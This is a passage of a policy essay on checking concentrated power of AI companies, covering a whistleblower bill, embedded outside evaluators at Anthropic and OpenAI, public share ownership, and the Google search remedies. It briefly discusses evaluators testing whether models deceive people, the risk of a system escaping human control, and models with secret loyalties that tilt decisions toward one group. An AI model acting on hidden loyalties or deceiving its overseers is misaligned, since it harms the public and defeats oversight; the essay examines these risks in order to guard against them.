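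The bill is not law. The Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions when it was introduced on 15 May 2025, and Legisletter's *S. 1792* showed no further action as of June 2026. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list from August, did not include it among enacted laws. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups have written to the committee's chairman in support. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

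Gitau and colleagues support the bill but find gaps in it. It would protect an employee who reports a danger only if the company had also failed to "appropriately respond" to it. The employee would have to prove both the danger and the inadequate response, and the company could point to any response, however cosmetic. The bill would not protect reports about violations of state law, although states have regulated AI faster than Congress has.

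The bill also includes no fine. If a company dismisses an engineer who earns $300,000 a year and the engineer wins the case two years later, double back pay comes to $1.2 million. Gitau and colleagues propose a fine of up to 1% of worldwide revenue, or up to $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion.

In answerable Ostrand, a law like this would mainly produce ordinary safety complaints, some of them mistaken. It would do little harm as long as employees took their complaints to officials rather than competitors. In captive Ostrand, an engineer who revealed that a supplier could cut off hostile newspapers might be awarded back pay and change nothing else, but parliament would have learnt about a power the supplier had never needed to use.

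Whistleblower protection also becomes less effective as companies automate. Suppose ten engineers know about a supplier's plan, and each decides independently whether to report it. If each has a 5% chance of reporting without protection and a 15% chance with it (both figures are invented), protection raises the chance that at least one reports from 40% to 80%. If AI does most of the work and only two people know, protection raises that chance from 10% to just 28%. Longview suggests researching whether AI systems in government could report illegal requests themselves. Somebody would have to decide what the AI should treat as illegal, including when an order looks valid but a court might later strike it down.

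### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators could fill part of this gap. Until recently, they often tested a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do harm inside the company during development. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, which nobody can examine by testing the model alone.

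In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it will not publish all of its evidence about risk, because some could help malicious actors or competitors, but that outsiders can examine the evidence and publish their conclusions.

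OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on site. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the terms fell short of the promise.

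The terms on which evaluators may publish have varied. In June 2026 METR (2026) reported on a new OpenAI model before its release. In October Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an earlier agreement that gave them less access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on eleven weeks of work at the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a four-month study by six people at OpenAI.

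| Work | What the company could hold back | What the evaluator could say anyway |
|---|---|---|
| METR on an OpenAI model | Conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information | Anything based only on public information |
| Jurkovic and colleagues on Anthropic's report | The whole review, or any part of it | Nothing guaranteed |
| METR at Anthropic | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
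| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential evidence, and employees' statements that OpenAI will not confirm and Apollo cannot establish independently | How these limits affect its conclusions |

Anthropic made no redactions to the review by Jurkovic and colleagues. By informal agreement, OpenAI checked METR's report only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR still warned the public not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight", because OpenAI had the legal right to block some conclusions. Like someone under Pettit's kindly master, an evaluator that needs permission to publish is not independent, even if it always gets permission.

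The later agreements are better in this respect, though they leave large gaps. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk at Anthropic, but the company redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR was able to list the important gaps, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to rely on METR's interpretation of it.

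Independent scrutiny can reveal disagreements that outsiders would otherwise not hear about. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

A month before Anthropic announced the new access, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff, that it was too close to the company, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Such ties can put an evaluator at risk of capture, meaning control by the party it is supposed to check, even without bribery.

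METR has partial answers to the first two complaints. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that it takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies provide access and free use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff did the eleven weeks of work at Anthropic, from mid-August to late October. METR can afford more people, since it reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

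Gyges's third complaint is the most serious, and only a law that makes access a right could resolve it. Such a law should also protect evaluators. Gitau and colleagues point out that the whistleblower bill would not cover people who examine an AI company's models while working for another organisation, so it would probably not protect METR's staff at Anthropic.

Embedded evaluators would have little downside for answerable Ostrand, apart from the risk of leaks. In captive Ostrand, the suppliers could send them home as soon as they found anything embarrassing. Ostrand would also need to give them different questions. The American evaluators mostly study whether models deceive people or speed up AI research, not whether a ministry could still pay pensions without a particular supplier.

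### Experts for parliaments and courts

The inspectors in captive Ostrand may enter any data centre but don't understand what they find there. Asterisk describes a milder version of the same problem in the United States, where Congress relies on lobbyists, the executive branch and a few experts of varying independence. Until 1995, Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment, which gave it nonpartisan advice on scientific and technical questions. Asterisk proposes reviving the office, an idea with support in both parties.

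Asterisk's more ambitious proposal is a federally funded network of technical experts for state attorneys general, state regulators and courts. State attorneys general do much of the enforcement against AI companies, but most lack the staff to evaluate the products. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which already employs technologists and works with the states on consumer cases, would host the network. According to Asterisk, this would probably require a Democratic president and at least one Democratic chamber of Congress, because Republicans are generally wary of helping regulators bring more lawsuits.

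Experts would be useful under either diagnosis. Suppose answerable Ostrand hires 50 engineers for 10 million a year in total, and the suppliers owe 5 billion in tax. The engineers would pay for themselves if they found undeclared tax equal to another 0.2% of that amount. In captive Ostrand, they could tell a judge that a supplier's logs for the relevant week were missing. They could not make the supplier hand over those logs, so their value depends on whether a court or regulator can enforce its orders.

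The bodies that employ the experts would gain power, which is a good reason not to put all the experts in one ministry. Asterisk stresses that Congress should write this expert capacity into law. That may not be enough, since Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment by law in 1972 and defunded it 23 years later. A network at the FTC would also need protection from the White House, because the president nominates the commissioners. Funding for several years at a time would make a congressional office or an FTC network harder to punish for an unwelcome report.

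### Access to the strongest models

Hadshar would like several branches of government to have the best AI systems, because checks and balances developed over centuries to work at human speed. Suppose a ministry in Ostrand uses AI to draft 500 decrees in a week, and parliament's clerks can review 20 a week. The clerks would need 25 weeks to review them all. If one decree removed a court's powers, the court might be unable to do anything about it by the time the clerks found it. With AI as good as the ministry's, they might find it within days.

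Longview would extend the idea beyond government, so that every journalist, judge and legislative aide could have the equivalent of an expert research team. It expects the market to provide too few such tools by default. In answerable Ostrand, the tools would be a useful public service that shortened court queues and improved reporting, though they would require licence fees and introduce some new kinds of mistake. They would also strengthen weaker institutions relative to the ministries and companies that can already afford such help.

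In captive Ostrand, access could make things worse, because judges would be using a supplier's model to decide cases about that supplier. Longview warns of models with secret loyalties, which could tilt millions of small decisions towards one person or group. One partial safeguard is to compute a short fingerprint of the numbers that make up a model and compare it with the one recorded in an independent registry. A match shows that the court is using the version the auditors examined, though they may have missed something. Using models from competing suppliers would also help, provided the suppliers didn't share an interest in the case.

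Wider access can also spread dangerous capabilities. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, note that decentralising AI may make the law harder to enforce, and that restricting offensive capabilities may weaken useful ones. For instance, an auditor testing the security of a supplier's systems needs many of a hacker's skills.

The danger depends on the form of access. Judges could use a model on the supplier's servers, where safeguards and logs would limit misuse, but the supplier could read their questions or cut them off. If the court ran its own copy, the supplier could do neither, but there would be one more copy to steal. For parliament, the highest court and the audit office, independence is probably worth the risk of keeping three well-guarded copies. That doesn't justify a copy in every newsroom, where access to the supplier's servers under a contract that forbids retaliation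 would be safer.

### When nobody can act on the findings

Critics of transparency say it changes little unless somebody has the power to act on what it reveals. In Ostrand's loss table, scrutiny did no better than payments whenever a regulator could not force the supplier to correct a fault. The ministers of captive Ostrand already know they depend on the suppliers, and publishing a report about that dependence would not end it.

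It is also unclear what an auditor should check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people are discussing verification before the science can support it. AI companies don't make standardised safety claims that outsiders could test, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. She wants the evidence to be public because researchers cannot develop standards from private judgements. Anthropic's redactions therefore do more harm than they would in accounting, where an auditor can certify hidden figures against rules that everyone knows.

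Disclosure is still useful, though these points are good reasons not to rely on it alone. A finding that a regulator ignores may still persuade a customer to leave or a court to hear a case. Disclosure also helps Ostrand's advisers work out whether Ostrand is answerable or captive. If evaluators publish a serious fault and the supplier ignores it without consequences, that is evidence about who is in control, because in answerable Ostrand the publication would lead to a correction. Disclosure is therefore most valuable when the advisers are unsure which Ostrand they are in, and least valuable when everyone already knows it is captive.

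### Moving power from one holder to another

Hadshar acknowledges that some measures may only change who is likely to take over. Tools that help citizens coordinate would also help people planning a coup. The coup's opponents would probably benefit more, because a million people can't meet in one room as ten plotters can. But if the plotters control the supplier, they can switch the tool off for everyone else.

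Her harder example is audits for secret loyalties in AI models. These audits could stop a company from building a model that would help it seize power, but they could also stop a well-meaning company from secretly keeping the ability to disable its systems if the government misused them. Officials, in turn, could abuse government oversight of AI companies. Longview similarly warns that states could use checks on the integrity of models to control how companies train them.

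Suppose a supplier has a 4% chance of taking over Ostrand and the government has a 2% chance. Audits reduce the supplier's chance to 1% but raise the government's to 4%, so the total risk falls from 6% to 5%. If audits raised the government's chance to 6%, the total would be 7%, and Ostrand would be safer without them. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. But an adviser who counts only the reduction in the supplier's chance will overrate the audits.

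The American government's dispute with Anthropic shows that companies can act as a check on the state. According to Asterisk, the Department of Defense retaliated and tried to designate the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The government would have found it harder to punish the company if it had used a secret switch instead of refusing openly.

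Even so, a secret switch is a poor safeguard. Everyone who relied on the system would depend on the good intentions of whoever controlled the switch, which is domination on Pettit's definition. Longview proposes instead that companies decide in advance what they will refuse to supply to governments, and under which publicly visible conditions. Parliament and the courts could contest such a policy because it would be public. The company would still need legal protection against retaliation, and that protection would have to work even against the government.

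### Law for a hostile executive

Asterisk proposes designing AI law to keep working when the executive branch doesn't cooperate. Engineers call a system's ability to keep working when parts of it fail "graceful degradation", as when an aeroplane lands after losing an engine. American AI policy has mostly lacked this quality because it assumes a cooperative executive branch. President Biden's executive order on AI lasted only until the first week of the next administration. For each law, parliament should therefore ask who has to act for it to work, and what happens if they refuse.

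The whistleblower bill's route to federal court allows a second institution to take over when the first one stalls. Suppose a ministry in Ostrand has a 70% chance of enforcing a law against a supplier. If an employee or customer can also go to court, and the court independently has a 70% chance of enforcing it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 91%. A regional prosecutor with the same powers would raise it to about 97%. But if all three rely on the same supplier's software, they may fail together, and the extra routes would then add little.

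Distributing authority can also mean requiring several institutions to agree. If the ministry, the court and the prosecutor all had to approve each action, the chance of enforcement would fall to 34%. Requiring joint approval suits dangerous powers such as seizing a data centre, where wrongly approving an action is worse than wrongly blocking it. Any one institution should be able to carry out inspections or protect whistleblowers on its own.

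Asterisk acknowledges that distributed authority could slow down a future government with good policies, and that some state experiments will be unwise. Extra enforcers can also cause more false alarms. If each of three enforcers independently had a 5% chance of harassing a blameless supplier, the chance that at least one would do so is about 14%. Ostrand could accept that risk for inspections, since an unjustified one costs a supplier only some time and money, but it should not let each of the three institutions order a break-up on its own.

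## Payments, taxes and ownership shares

Payments would do more for the incomes of Ostrand's workers than inspectors or whistleblowers, but in the loss table they reduce the loss under domination only from 100 to 90. That estimate assumes an ordinary payment, which parliament can cancel in any budget and which gives nobody a say over the suppliers. Ostrand could make the payments harder to cancel or give recipients votes over the suppliers, and either change might help if the suppliers turn out to dominate the country.

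### Three features of an income remedy

How well an income remedy protects people against domination depends on how much it pays, whether anyone can withdraw it, and whether it carries a vote or some other say. The table compares five designs for Ostrand on these points, using invented amounts.

| Design | Amount for each adult | Who can withdraw it | Say over the suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary monthly payment | 1,000 a month | Parliament, by a simple majority | None |
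| Constitutionally protected payment | 1,000 a month | Parliament, by a two-thirds majority in two successive terms | None |
| Personal capital account | 20,000 once, which earns about 800 a year | Parliament, but owners could sue for compensation | None, unless owners can vote the shares in it |
| Public shares without votes | A yearly dividend that depends on profits | Parliament, by selling the shares or spending the dividends elsewhere | None |
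| Public shares with votes | The same dividend | Parliament, in the same ways | Votes at each supplier, cast by a public fund |

The size of a regular payment matters most when it is close to the cost of living. Suppose a nurse spends 2,000 a month, has 3,000 in savings and wants to leave a bad employer. Without a payment, the savings last six weeks. With 1,000 a month they last three months, and with 1,800 they last fifteen. With 2,000, the nurse never has to go back. The capital account would cover ten months of spending, but only once.

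Money that people already hold is harder to take away than money they are waiting for. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) gives the example of the Greenhouse Gas Reduction Fund, a climate programme under President Biden. The government took two years to commit the grants, and the recipients still didn't have the money when President Trump returned to office and ended the programme.

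In captive Ostrand, legal protection solves only part of the problem. The state collects taxes and pays people through the suppliers' software, so a supplier could stop or underfund a payment that no politician may legally change.

Giving people shares with votes redistributes control of a company as well as income. *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) uses the same distinction to sort proposals for public ownership of AI companies, by which would redistribute the gains and which would strengthen public oversight.

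### How money can protect people

A nurse who can live for fifteen months without wages can refuse an employer who demands silence about a supplier. The employer may still be free to fire the nurse at will, but the threat of dismissal is much weaker. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect basic financial security to give bargaining power to young people looking for work and to older people who have lost their jobs to AI.

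People can also pool their money. If a million Ostranders could each spare 20 a year, together they would have 20 million a year for a strike fund, an independent newspaper or the bakery chain's lawyers. But each of these also depends on something money cannot buy. A strike works only while employers need the strikers. In captive Ostrand, the bakery chain would lose however good its lawyers were.

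Taxing the owners of AI might also slow the growth of their political influence. A campaigner quoted in Common Dreams' *Public Warning* (2026) says that AI money already distorts American democracy and will now have "billions more to shape the rules meant to hold it accountable." Ramzanali's *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026) lists checking power as one purpose of such taxes. Rau and Stokes found a link between inequality and democratic erosion, which gives the idea some support, though their finding concerns elected leaders rather than companies.

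A small tax would hardly affect political spending. Suppose an owner worth 10 billion spends 100 million on campaigns. After a 5% wealth tax, the owner still has 9.5 billion and can spend the same 100 million. A limit on campaign spending would do more, and Wilkins and Tucker recommend reforming campaign finance for much the same reason.

### Dependence on whoever pays

A payment that someone can withdraw gives that person power over the recipients, and a larger payment gives more power. A household that earns 1,800 a month and receives 200 from the state could manage without the 200, but a household with no work that receives all 2,000 from the state cannot risk offending whoever sets the budget. The payment that freed the nurse from every employer would make the nurse dependent on the payer. If Ostrand raises the payment without protecting it from withdrawal, it may replace domination by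 employers with domination by whoever controls the payment.

This can happen without anyone making a threat, as in Hadshar's imagined handout election. RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* makes a related point about basic income, arguing that any transfer funded by AI profits lasts only as long as it has political support. It contrasts such transfers with a proposal to give people equity in the models their data helped to train.

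The hedge fund Bridgewater has proposed a 35% tax on AI use, according to *Bridgewater Pitched Policymakers on an AI “Token Tax”* (2026). The tax would be measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, and Bridgewater estimates that it could raise as much as $600 billion by 2030. The government would use the money to buy shares in leading AI companies and give them directly to citizens, so that politicians had less control over how and when people were paid. Critics ask whether buying the shares would be more public support for the industry. The purchases could also push up share prices, which would benefit existing shareholders.

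Payments can also hide a loss of control. People who have become poorer complain, sue and vote governments out, which tests whether anyone can still overrule the suppliers. If a payment replaces every lost wage, they may stop doing so. An adviser who sees fewer lawsuits cannot tell whether customers are satisfied or have given up, so the payment makes a loss of control easier to miss. Ostrand would need to keep checking whether a ministry can change suppliers, even when nobody is complaining.

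### Anthropic's capital accounts

In its Economic Policy Framework of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposes giving every American an investment account. The federal government has already created accounts for newborns. Anthropic would make them permanent and extend them first to young adults starting work and to workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, then to all working-age adults. Holders could withdraw money for retraining, moving house and other costs of changing jobs. Shares in AI companies could provide part of the funding. As an AI company, Anthropic has a direct interest in which remedies governments choose.

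Anthropic wants the accounts to start while unemployment is still normal, because they grow slowly. It acknowledges that the accounts would not cushion job losses in the near term and says governments must combine them with income support. A deposit of 5,000 that grows by 5% a year reaches about 12,000 after eighteen years. After two years it reaches only about 5,500, which would cover the nurse's living costs for less than three months.

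The accounts are harder to take away, since the money belongs to the holder. But depending on the spending rules, a worker who wanted to leave an abusive employer before finding another job, or to support colleagues on strike, might not qualify for a withdrawal meant for retraining or relocation. If an official decided each case, the worker would need the official's permission to use the money. Anthropic doesn't propose any voting rights for account holders.

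Funding the accounts with AI shares would give people a reason to protect the AI companies. Suppose an Ostrander has 20,000 entirely in the three suppliers, and a break-up would reduce their share price by 30%. The Ostrander would lose 6,000 and might well vote against the break-up. If the 20,000 were instead in a broad investment fund with a tenth of its money in the suppliers, the loss on those shares would be 600. The broad fund would also give people less of the gain from AI. If the suppliers doubled in value and nothing else changed, the account would grow by 2,000 instead of 20,000. Still, the broad fund is the safer choice for a country that may later have to act against its suppliers.

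### A tax paid in shares

In *Sharing the Algorithm* (2025), the American law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that AI companies should pay a tax in shares instead of cash. For example, a company with 100 shares that owed half its equity would issue 100 new shares to the public, halving every existing owner's portion. The public would have a stake even in a young company that was still making losses and paid no income tax. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect companies to challenge the tax in court as an unconstitutional seizure of property.

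They do not specify what kind of shares the companies would issue, and the choice makes a large difference. Suppose one of Ostrand's suppliers has 10 founders' shares with ten votes each and 90 ordinary shares with one vote each. The founders own 10% of the company but have 53% of the votes. The supplier then issues 100 new shares to pay the tax.

| New shares | Public's part of the dividends | Public's votes | Founders' votes |
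|---|---|---|---|
| Non-voting | 50% | 0% | 53% |
| Ordinary | 50% | 34% | 34% |
| The existing mixture | 50% | 50% | 26% |

A politician could truthfully say in all three cases that the public owned half the company, but with non-voting shares, the founders would have as much control as before.

Choosing who holds the shares may involve a trade-off between secure payouts and influence over companies. If each citizen received a few shares, politicians would find it hard to take them back, but Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect most of the influence to disappear, because small shareholders are usually passive. A public fund could vote all the shares together, but whoever controlled the fund would also control the payouts.

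In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which is based on the proposal. As Wu describes it, the bill would take 50% of every "systemically important" company in the AI industry, from developers to chipmakers, to make annual payments to every American. An independent commission would hold the shares, and the fund would have seats on the companies' boards. The bill has not become law and, like the whistleblower bill, will lapse when the current Congress ends.

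The bill goes further than *Sharing the Algorithm*, which proposed a one-time tax at a rate too low to give the public a controlling stake. A fund with half the votes could block any decision that needed a majority, and could pass one with the support of a single small shareholder. Bearer-Friend and Polcz support the bill anyway. They write that the fund could regularly sell shares without losing influence, which seems too optimistic. Selling 2% of a company each year would cut its stake from 50% to 30% in ten years.

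The payments might also be smaller than people expect. Sanders values the stake at $7 trillion, or about $20,000 per American. But Wilkins and Tucker point out that as long as the government keeps the shares, it receives only the dividends, which they estimate at tens of billions of dollars a year. If the dividends were $50 billion, each American would receive about $150 a year.

The main alternative to a tax is a voluntary deal. R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* (2026) describes an OpenAI proposal to give the American government 5% of the company. Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026), in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, argue that a tax is the best way to secure the public's position as co-owner. In their article on the Sanders bill, they warn that a negotiated stake would probably carry no voting rights and that this administration or the next could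 cancel it. If they are right, the voluntary stake would be worse than the tax on all three features.

### Public shares and state power

Wilkins and Tucker, who work at the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, support government ownership of shares more for the influence than for the money. They want the government to use shareholder votes and board seats to affect decisions that voters cannot reach now. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, for example, uses its shares to limit executives' pay and to get employees represented on company boards.

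Wilkins and Tucker concede that the American government might use such power badly. A cautious administration might never vote against management, while one like Trump's might press companies to enrich the president's family. Closer ties between government and companies could also increase corruption in both. They want Congress to oversee how officials vote the shares, as it oversees regulators.

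The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, called government stakes in AI corporations "fundamentally unworkable" in its November newsletter, *The Corner Newsletter* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, warned that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that had already begun. Trump endorsed the idea of public stakes hours later.

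Another objection, made in Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), is that public ownership entangles the public interest with the companies' profits and valuations. If Ostrand owned half the shares in its suppliers, a safety rule that reduced their value by 100 billion would cost the public fund 50 billion. A minister who had hoped to spend the dividends might therefore delay the rule.

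It's also doubtful that votes attached to publicly owned shares would be democratic. *Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?* (2026) argues that public ownership certainly brings strong bureaucratic oversight, which is not the same as democratic control. Ostranders could vote out a government whose fund managers ignored them, but they would also be judging it on schools and hospitals in the same election.

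Wilkins and Tucker report that the Trump administration forced US Steel to reopen a plant in Granite City, Illinois, within months of gaining partial control over the company. They count this as a success, and the steelworkers there may well agree. But a government with similar control over an AI supplier could make it cut off a newspaper. Klaassen (2026) reports in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* that the American government now has stakes in 40 companies, and describes the stakes as bids for control without an exit strategy.

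Public shares check a company if the people who vote them are independent of both the company and the government. They combine corporate and state power if a minister who already regulates the company and buys its services can also direct its board. The Sanders bill falls between these two cases. Bearer-Friend and Polcz describe its commission as a bipartisan body modelled on the Federal Reserve, America's central bank. The president would nominate its members and the Senate would confirm them, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit*. A president whose party controlled the Senate could gradually fill the commission with allies, unless the rules on party balance prevented it.

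A single fund would also have great influence over every major AI company at once. Suppose someone who wants to control Ostrand's AI has a 20% chance of taking over the board of any one supplier, and each attempt is independent. The chance of taking over all three boards would be less than 1%. If one public fund could direct all three suppliers and were just as easy to take over, the chance would be 20%. These figures are invented, but the fund would make Ostrand safer only if it were far harder to take over than a company.

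In captive Ostrand, the ministers would probably appoint fund managers who left the suppliers alone, as the ministers themselves do. If the managers did take command of the suppliers, the danger would be the same as if a ministry had seized them. Voting shares are most useful earlier, when the suppliers are already powerful but parliament can still appoint people willing to vote against them.

### Taxing the rich without changing their companies

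In *Billionaires Are the Symptom, Not the Disease*, Marquis (2026) supports wealth taxes but argues that wealth will keep concentrating in the same hands until governments confront corporate power directly. He wrote before California's November vote on a one-time 5% tax on the net worth of the state's billionaires.

Judging by his own figures, such a tax might change little. Forbes counted 3,428 billionaires worldwide in 2026, worth $20.1 trillion, $4 trillion more than a year earlier. A one-time 5% tax on all of them would have raised about $1 trillion, or a quarter of that increase. An annual tax would do more to limit their wealth, but it could still leave their companies' power intact. If a founder with 60% of a supplier's votes sold a twentieth of their shares to pay the tax, they would still have 57%. The supplier would also keep its government contracts, and ministers would depend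 on it just as much.

Marquis's argument applies to any tax paid in cash, including the token tax. It applies less to a tax paid in voting shares, which could reduce the founder's votes from 60% to 30%. Even then, the supplier would have as much power over Ostrand as before, and the fund would gain a large say in how the supplier used that power.

None of this is a reason to reject a wealth tax in answerable Ostrand, where parliament can already overrule the suppliers and mainly needs the revenue.

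### Design features that make an income remedy robust

If Ostrand can tolerate a regret of 35, as in the earlier example, an income remedy would have to reduce the loss under domination from 90 to 45. Protecting the payment would help, but it's unlikely to halve the loss, because ministers would still need the suppliers. An income remedy will therefore probably have to be combined with a control remedy, either as a separate measure or in the form of votes.

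The payment should be close to the cost of living, and nobody should be able to stop it as a punishment. At 1,000 a month for 10 million adults, it would cost 120 billion a year, so fixing the amount permanently in the constitution could do great damage if the income from AI fell short. Parliament could keep the right to change the rate for everyone at a year's notice, while the courts prevented officials from cutting off a particular person, town or profession. A government would then find it hard to use the payment against its critics, because any cut would also affect its own supporters.

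The payments also have to continue during a dispute with a supplier. Ostrand's central bank could keep several months of payments in reserve and, as a test, make one payment a year using only its own computers. If that payment failed, parliament would learn of the weakness before a supplier could exploit it. The money should come from general taxes or a broad investment fund, so that people don't lose most of their income when parliament acts against the suppliers.

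Any voting rights should be split among several funds with separately chosen managers, and the funds should publish how they vote. Ostrand could let the funds use their votes only to block a few kinds of decision, such as cutting off a customer without a court order. This would make it harder for the government to run the suppliers through the funds, but the public would also give up some of the influence that Wilkins and Tucker want it to have.

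A proposal called "basic income" or "public ownership" may lack these features. A basic income that officials can suspend for particular people protects them less than a smaller payment that courts will enforce. Public ownership through non-voting shares gives the public a payment of uncertain size but no vote on how the company is run.

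## Break-ups and duties to share

Public shares change who votes on a supplier's decisions but leave the company whole. Ostrand could instead break up its suppliers, or require them to share what gives them their advantage, such as data, patents or computing services. Courts have used both remedies against monopolies for decades, and economists have measured the effects of one large sharing order.

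### How the two remedies work

Suppose one of Ostrand's suppliers owns both the AI model that the pension office uses and the data centres on which rival models run. Whenever the pension office considers switching to a rival, the supplier can raise that rival's rent or cut off its access. If Ostrand makes the supplier sell the data centres, the new owner has no particular reason to favour the supplier's model. This remedy works without monitoring because the supplier no longer controls the rivals' rent or access.

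Under a sharing duty, the supplier keeps the data centres but must rent them to rivals on fair terms. It still has the motive and the means to favour its own model, so an inspector has to check prices, speeds and repair times for as long as the duty lasts. If the supplier fixes its own faults in one hour and a rival's in six, the inspector has to be able to tell whether the supplier is discriminating or the rival reported the faults badly.

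A break-up does more damage than a sharing duty if the diagnosis is wrong, which is why its loss under relative decline in Ostrand's table is 40. Merging the two halves again may not undo the damage, because engineers will have left, customers will have signed new contracts, and each half will have built its own version of systems they used to share. Ending a sharing duty takes one order and leaves the supplier's business intact. The supplier can switch off a rival's access to a service, but it cannot take back data that the rival has already copied and learned from.

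### The Google search case

In August 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in internet search and in the text advertisements beside the results. For more than a decade Google had paid phone makers, mobile carriers and browser developers to make its search engine the default, on terms that kept rivals out. It paid more than $26 billion in 2021. The defaults brought Google more queries, which it used to improve its results, and this made it harder for its partners to choose another search engine. Its share of American searches rose from 80% in 2009 to 89% in 2020.

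Mehta then explained his choice of remedy in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued that September, where he complained that choosing one required him to "gaze into a crystal ball". The two sides agreed on little beyond a ban on exclusive contracts.

| | What the Justice Department and the states asked for | What Google offered | What Mehta ordered |
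|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, Google's browser | Immediate sale | No sale | No sale |
| Android, its phone operating system | Possible sale after five years if competition had not grown substantially | No sale | No sale |
| Exclusive contracts | Ban | Ban | Ban, and no payments tied to a default for more than a year |
| Payments to partners | Ban on nearly all | No ban | No ban for now |
| Data for rivals | Search index, user data and advertising data | None | Some index and user data |
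| Google's results and ads for rivals to display | Licences | None | Five-year licences, with declining use |
| Duration | Up to 10 years | 3 years | 6 years |

### Why Google kept Chrome

About 20% of American searches go through Chrome's default setting, which sends them to Google. A new owner could have offered that default to another search engine. Mehta accepted that the default contributed to Google's dominance, but he gave several reasons for refusing to order a sale of Chrome.

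Mehta's most important reason for refusing to break up Google was causation. Google had also succeeded by lawful means, such as good results and steady investment, and he could not find that its illegal contracts had caused enough of its dominance to justify a break-up. His appeals court requires a clearer causal link for a break-up than for milder remedies. The government had also not shown that milder remedies would fail. Selling Chrome would also have gone further than the violation required, because the problem was one setting in the browser and most of its users are outside the United States.

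Mehta also expected a sale of Chrome to go badly, because Chrome relies on Google for account sign-in, data storage and protection against cyberattacks. One witness feared that a separated Chrome would be much worse than the current product. Mehta doubted that a buyer could recreate these services without making the browser worse.

Once the government has proved a violation, American courts are supposed to resolve doubts about the remedy in its favour, but they set a higher threshold for break-ups. This is in line with Kaivanto's model, because a break-up does more harm when it is wrong. The approach is sensible but incomplete, since the causal test concerns how Google got its power, and an adviser in Ostrand would also want to know what happens if Google keeps it.

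Mehta's decision about the payments may have mattered more than his refusal to order the sale of Chrome. The government's own economist, Tasneem Chipty, estimated that the sale would move only about 7% of the market from Google to its rivals, leaving Google with more than four fifths of American searches. She estimated that banning the payments could move 31%, although Mehta found that figure speculative.

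He refused the ban because it might harm Google's partners. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, feared that losing Google's payments could put it out of business. Apple might have kept Google as the default anyway, because its customers preferred it, and Google would then have saved the roughly $20 billion a year it had been paying Apple.

### Generative AI and the choice of error

At Google's 2023 liability trial, no witness described AI chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines. At the remedies hearing in spring 2025, the first witness put them at the centre of the case. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, probably because of chatbots.

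Mehta used this evidence to extend the remedies to AI, so Google may not demand exclusive placement for its Gemini app, and companies such as OpenAI can apply for Google's search data. He also treated the new competition as a reason for restraint. Investors had put hundreds of billions of dollars into companies that might challenge Google, so he hoped Google would not simply outbid them for default placement.

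If chatbots displace search engines, a forced sale of Chrome would have broken up a popular product to solve an already fading problem. If Google instead carries its dominance from search into AI, Mehta will have chosen mild measures when stronger ones could have done the most good. He mainly risked the second error, and did so knowingly, since he wrote that continued payments could weaken the other remedies.

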